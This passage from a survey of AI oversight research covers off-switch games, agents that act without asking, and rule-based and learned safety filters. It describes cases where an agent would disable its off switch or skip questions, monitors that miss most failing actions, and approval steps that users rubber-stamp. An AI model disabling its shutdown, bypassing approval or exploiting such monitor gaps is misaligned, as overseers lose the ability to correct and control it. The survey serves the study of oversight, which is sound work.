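which beats acting at once only while e is below 0.4. With these payoffs, the threshold is the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99% sure of itself would therefore defer only to a person who errs less than 1% of the time. Sometimes this is what people would want. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

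Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve the problem, because a robot with little idea of what people want isn't much use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch and find out what the person prefers before deciding.

Later work showed how much these guarantees depend on the robot's beliefs. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives examples in which a programmer's mistake about the possible rewards removes the robot's incentive to obey.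 Carey prefers a guarantee that depends on one small, verified module to one that depends on all the agent's beliefs.

The agent may also misunderstand the person. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant that could book a hotel for somebody. It treats every value of the booking to her between −10 and 90 as equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she would decline a booking with negative value. The advantage of asking disappears if the assistant mishears just over 1.2% of her answers. Neth adds that an agent can have good reason not to ask if it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes or doubts that it will learn correctly from an answer.

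All these results describe agents that follow explicit decision rules, and Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to such rules. The theorems therefore can't be used to predict what a trained model will do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a different hope, which it attributes to Paul Christiano, that rewarding deference during training could make it a stable habit. This is plausible, but nobody has proved it.

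*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) shows that no single reward function can make an agent meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a broad class. Nayebi instead gives the agent several objectives in a strict order of priority.

### When the agent knows more than the person

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. A software agent, however, often reads files that its user never opens. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The code works on only one version of the person's operating system, either the old or the new. Only the person knows which version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code works on. The table shows the value of running the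 code. All four cases are equally likely, and not running it is worth 0.

| Computer | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a person with the old version should refuse, because running the code averages −1, and a person with the new version should agree, because it averages +2. The overall average is then 1. If the assistant instead runs old-version code without asking and waits only with new-version code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Even an assistant that has exactly the same goals as a perfectly rational person should therefore sometimes act without asking.

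If the assistant could say which code it had, the person could decide correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed. Smaller improvements are less reliable. In some of their examples, the agent defers less often under the best policy when the person has more information or the agent has less.

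Carey and Everitt (2023) need similar conditions in *Human Control* to prove that an agent that learns people's preferences will shut down when it should. Among other things, the agent must know what the person has observed, and the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown.

### Can an agent act more independently without harming the person?

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, a trained agent proposes an action and chooses either to *play* (act alone) or to *ask*. At the same time, the person chooses either to *trust* the agent or to *oversee* it. Oversight takes effect only if the agent asks, so when the agent plays, its action goes ahead even if the person chose to oversee.

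Under the main theorem, if switching from asking to playing in some state doesn't make the agent worse off, it doesn't make the person worse off either. This holds under two conditions. The first is that the game is a *Markov potential game*, which means there is a shared score, and when either party alone changes its policy, its own total reward changes by exactly as much as the score does. The second is that, apart from the shared score, the person gains nothing from being asked.

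Suppose the agent gains 3 by acting alone. The first condition implies that the shared score also rises by 3. The person's total reward is this shared score plus a private part that depends only on the agent's policy. The second condition implies that the private part doesn't fall when the agent stops asking, so the person gains at least 3.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give both parties the same reward, which makes the theorem almost obvious. A designer can program such a reward into an agent but not into a person. An agent rewarded for finishing quickly may gain by skipping a question that its user would have wanted to answer. The second condition fails for users who value the questions themselves, perhaps because they will have to maintain the agent's code later.

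Overman and Bayati prove a weaker result for parties whose rewards differ slightly. If each party's reward is within κ of a shared reward at every step, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40. If the shared reward is at most 1 per step, its discounted total is at most 100, so even a small difference in rewards allows a large loss.

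The theorem also compares only playing (acting alone) with asking. If a person trusts every request, both choices lead to the same action. Playing then saves the person a question, so it counts as an improvement even if the action is harmful.

A second theorem shows that if some pair of policies avoids every unsafe action, there is a safe pair that needs the least oversight, and neither party can reduce that oversight by safely changing its own policy. The designer has to specify which actions are unsafe in each state.

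Overman and Bayati tested the idea on 144 scenarios adapted from ToolEmu, a collection of simulated tasks for AI assistants. In one, a user asks the agent to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to trade or how much. One language model played the agent and another played the person. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, while the model playing the person chose oversight at 99.8% and 2.7%. However, the researchers had marked the risky steps in advance, and oversight always prevented the violation if the agent had asked. The test shows that two models can learn when to cooperate, but not that a real person would spot the problem.

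### Rules that check tool calls

A designer can check the agent's actions instead of relying on its willingness to ask. Tool calls have a fixed form, such as an instruction to buy a named item at a stated price, so a small program can inspect each one before it takes effect. If a user sets a spending limit of $50, the program keeps its own record of spending and blocks any purchase that would take the total above $50. The total starts at zero and every permitted purchase keeps it within the limit, so it never exceeds $50, no matter what the language model writes. This worst-case guarantee has the same proof by induction as the one for a safety filter.

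A guarantee that the agent will stay within a spending limit holds only if every purchase goes through the checking program and the prices are final. A free trial that later turns into a $60 subscription would pass the check and still break the limit. Similarly, a rule against deleting files outside one folder won't help if the agent can write a script that deletes them, unless the operating system enforces the rule.

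Many harms aren't visible in the tool call. In another ToolEmu scenario, the agent gives guests access to a smart lock. A rule can require that every guest is on a list and that access expires. But if the user never made clear who was invited, checking the rule won't show whether the agent has the right list.

Refusing a call may also come too late to save the task. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping agent with an overfull cart, a $50 budget and time to remove at most five items before checkout. If it removes cheap items first, it may no longer be able to get under the budget, just as a car can be outside the safe set before it hits anything. They trained a small language model as a safety filter, and it met the budget from seven of eight starting carts. The same model without the training met it from five, and GPT-4o, a larger general-purpose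 model, from seven. A simple rule blocking over-budget orders at checkout would have prevented overspending in all eight cases, but would have left some users with no shopping.

### Filters that rely on a learned judge

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, extend the safety filter to conversations and other interactions with people. Before the AI system replies, a monitor predicts whether a fallback policy could still prevent harm after that reply. If not, the filter replaces the reply. The designer specifies a range of things the person might do, and the prediction is based on the worst case in that range.

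Bajcsy and Fisac prove that the system never enters the failure set if the interaction starts in a state the monitor accepts, the person's behavior stays within the assumed range, and the monitor's predictions about the fallback policy are accurate. However, the failure set contains the states that the AI system itself classifies as possible failures. They distinguish these from the states in which a person is actually harmed, and give the example of a chatbot that may not detect the psychological effect of a racist remark it has made.

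Pandya and colleagues tested how accurate a learned monitor can be. Their filter, a fine-tuned language model, received a written description of a simulated car and the obstacles around it. When its fallback policy drove the car alone, 18.8% of runs failed, compared with 13.2% for a similar filter that received exact positions. The monitor detected only 56% of the actions that led to failure, because it overestimated how well the fallback policy could recover. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, failed in 59.4% of runs.

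The training needed a simulator that showed how each run ended, but Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks for software agents have no reliable one. They also found that a monitor trained to predict only the result of the next action intervened too late for the car to recover.

Other researchers filter text while the model is writing it. At each step, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*. In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to separate the hidden states of safe and unsafe answers, and use it as the barrier function in a CBF filter. When the hidden state is on the unsafe side, the filter shifts it towards the safe side, changing it as little as possible. The training labels apply to whole answers, so a harmless opening sentence counts as unsafe if the answer later becomes harmful.

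*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a minimum distance from the boundary of the toxic region, which leaves some room for modelling errors, and illustrates the method on a small language model. *C-SafeGen* (2026) takes a statistical approach. A guardrail model sorts answers into risk levels, and the certificate limits the resulting risk.

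| Method | What the proof covers | What depends on a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Spending rule | Recorded spending never exceeds the limit | Nothing |
| Bajcsy and Fisac | The system never enters a state it would itself judge a failure | Recognising harm and predicting whether the fallback policy works |
| Tran and colleagues | The correction satisfies the CBF condition for the learned boundary | Whether that boundary separates safe text from unsafe text |
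| Singh and colleagues | The text keeps a set distance from the boundary, under stated conditions | Where the boundary lies |
| *C-SafeGen* | The risk stays below a bound | What counts as risk |

The judge's error rate can matter a great deal. Suppose a certificate shows that a guardrail model, acting as the judge, would flag at most 5% of answers. If the model catches 80% of harmful answers, up to 6.25% of all answers could be harmful, and if it catches only half, up to 10% could be. Turning the certificate into a claim about real harm therefore requires measuring how often the guardrail model misses harmful answers.

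### Robots that run on language models

The guarantee carries over much better when the agent controls a physical machine. A conventional safety filter works on any command, so it can filter the commands of a vision-language-action model, the kind of robot controller that *SAPS* uses. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes CBF filters that override or adjust a language model's commands before the machine carries them out.

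The filter's usual conditions still apply, including up-to-date sensor data. Some vision-language-action models plan a whole sequence of movements from a single image. If the filter approves all of a one-second sequence at the start, it will miss a person who reaches in half a second later. The filter has to check each movement against fresh sensor data.

A robot arm that never hits anything can still pour water over a laptop if the filter's failure set doesn't include spills. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes certified robustness for complete robot movements as an open problem.

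A language model can also help write the constraint. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a model writes barrier functions for a simulated car, and a conventional method enforces them. Several different functions for the same lane-keeping rule produced the same path. But the method enforces any function it receives, so if the model writes one that doesn't match what the person meant, the car will reliably follow the wrong rule.

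### What is a person's approval worth?

If no rule or filter covers a possible harm, a designer can have the agent ask a person for approval. In the off-switch game, asking adds nothing if the person approves everything, because waiting is then worth 2, the same as acting at once.

A person may approve a harmful action even if they are paying attention. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that the shelf is about to collapse, but the operator can't see this. She knows only that 30% of such proposals are hazardous. A safe grasp is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840, so the average is

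0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49,

and she would let the robot go ahead. Asking her costs 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If both of them understood a question as a warning, she would stop the robot. Tong notes that the same thing can happen when a company's chief executive supervises a coding agent that has found a bug only it can see.

A question works as a warning only if the agent is selective about when it asks. With these payoffs, the operator should step in when the chance of a hazard is above about 34%. If the robot asked about every grasp, she would learn nothing from its questions, and the chance would stay at 30%, below that threshold. When hazards are rarer, the agent has to be far more selective. Suppose 1% of proposals are hazardous and the agent asks about all of those. If it also asks about more than roughly 2% of the safe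 ones, an operator who can't check the proposals herself does best by approving everything. A coding agent that asks permission for every command far exceeds that rate, so users who always click "approve" may be responding sensibly.

People can also ignore good advice. Pandya and colleagues tested a language model that warned a driver of danger, with the driver simulated by another language model. They gave the adviser the correct steering action, so its job was to persuade the driver to take it. The adviser cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. Real drivers may respond differently from either simulated driver.

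A high rate of correct approvals is weak evidence of safety. If 1% of requests are hazardous, a person who approves everything is right 99% of the time and stops none of the hazards. Measuring how well the approval step protects against hazards would require staging some, as it does for the supervisor of a learning agent.
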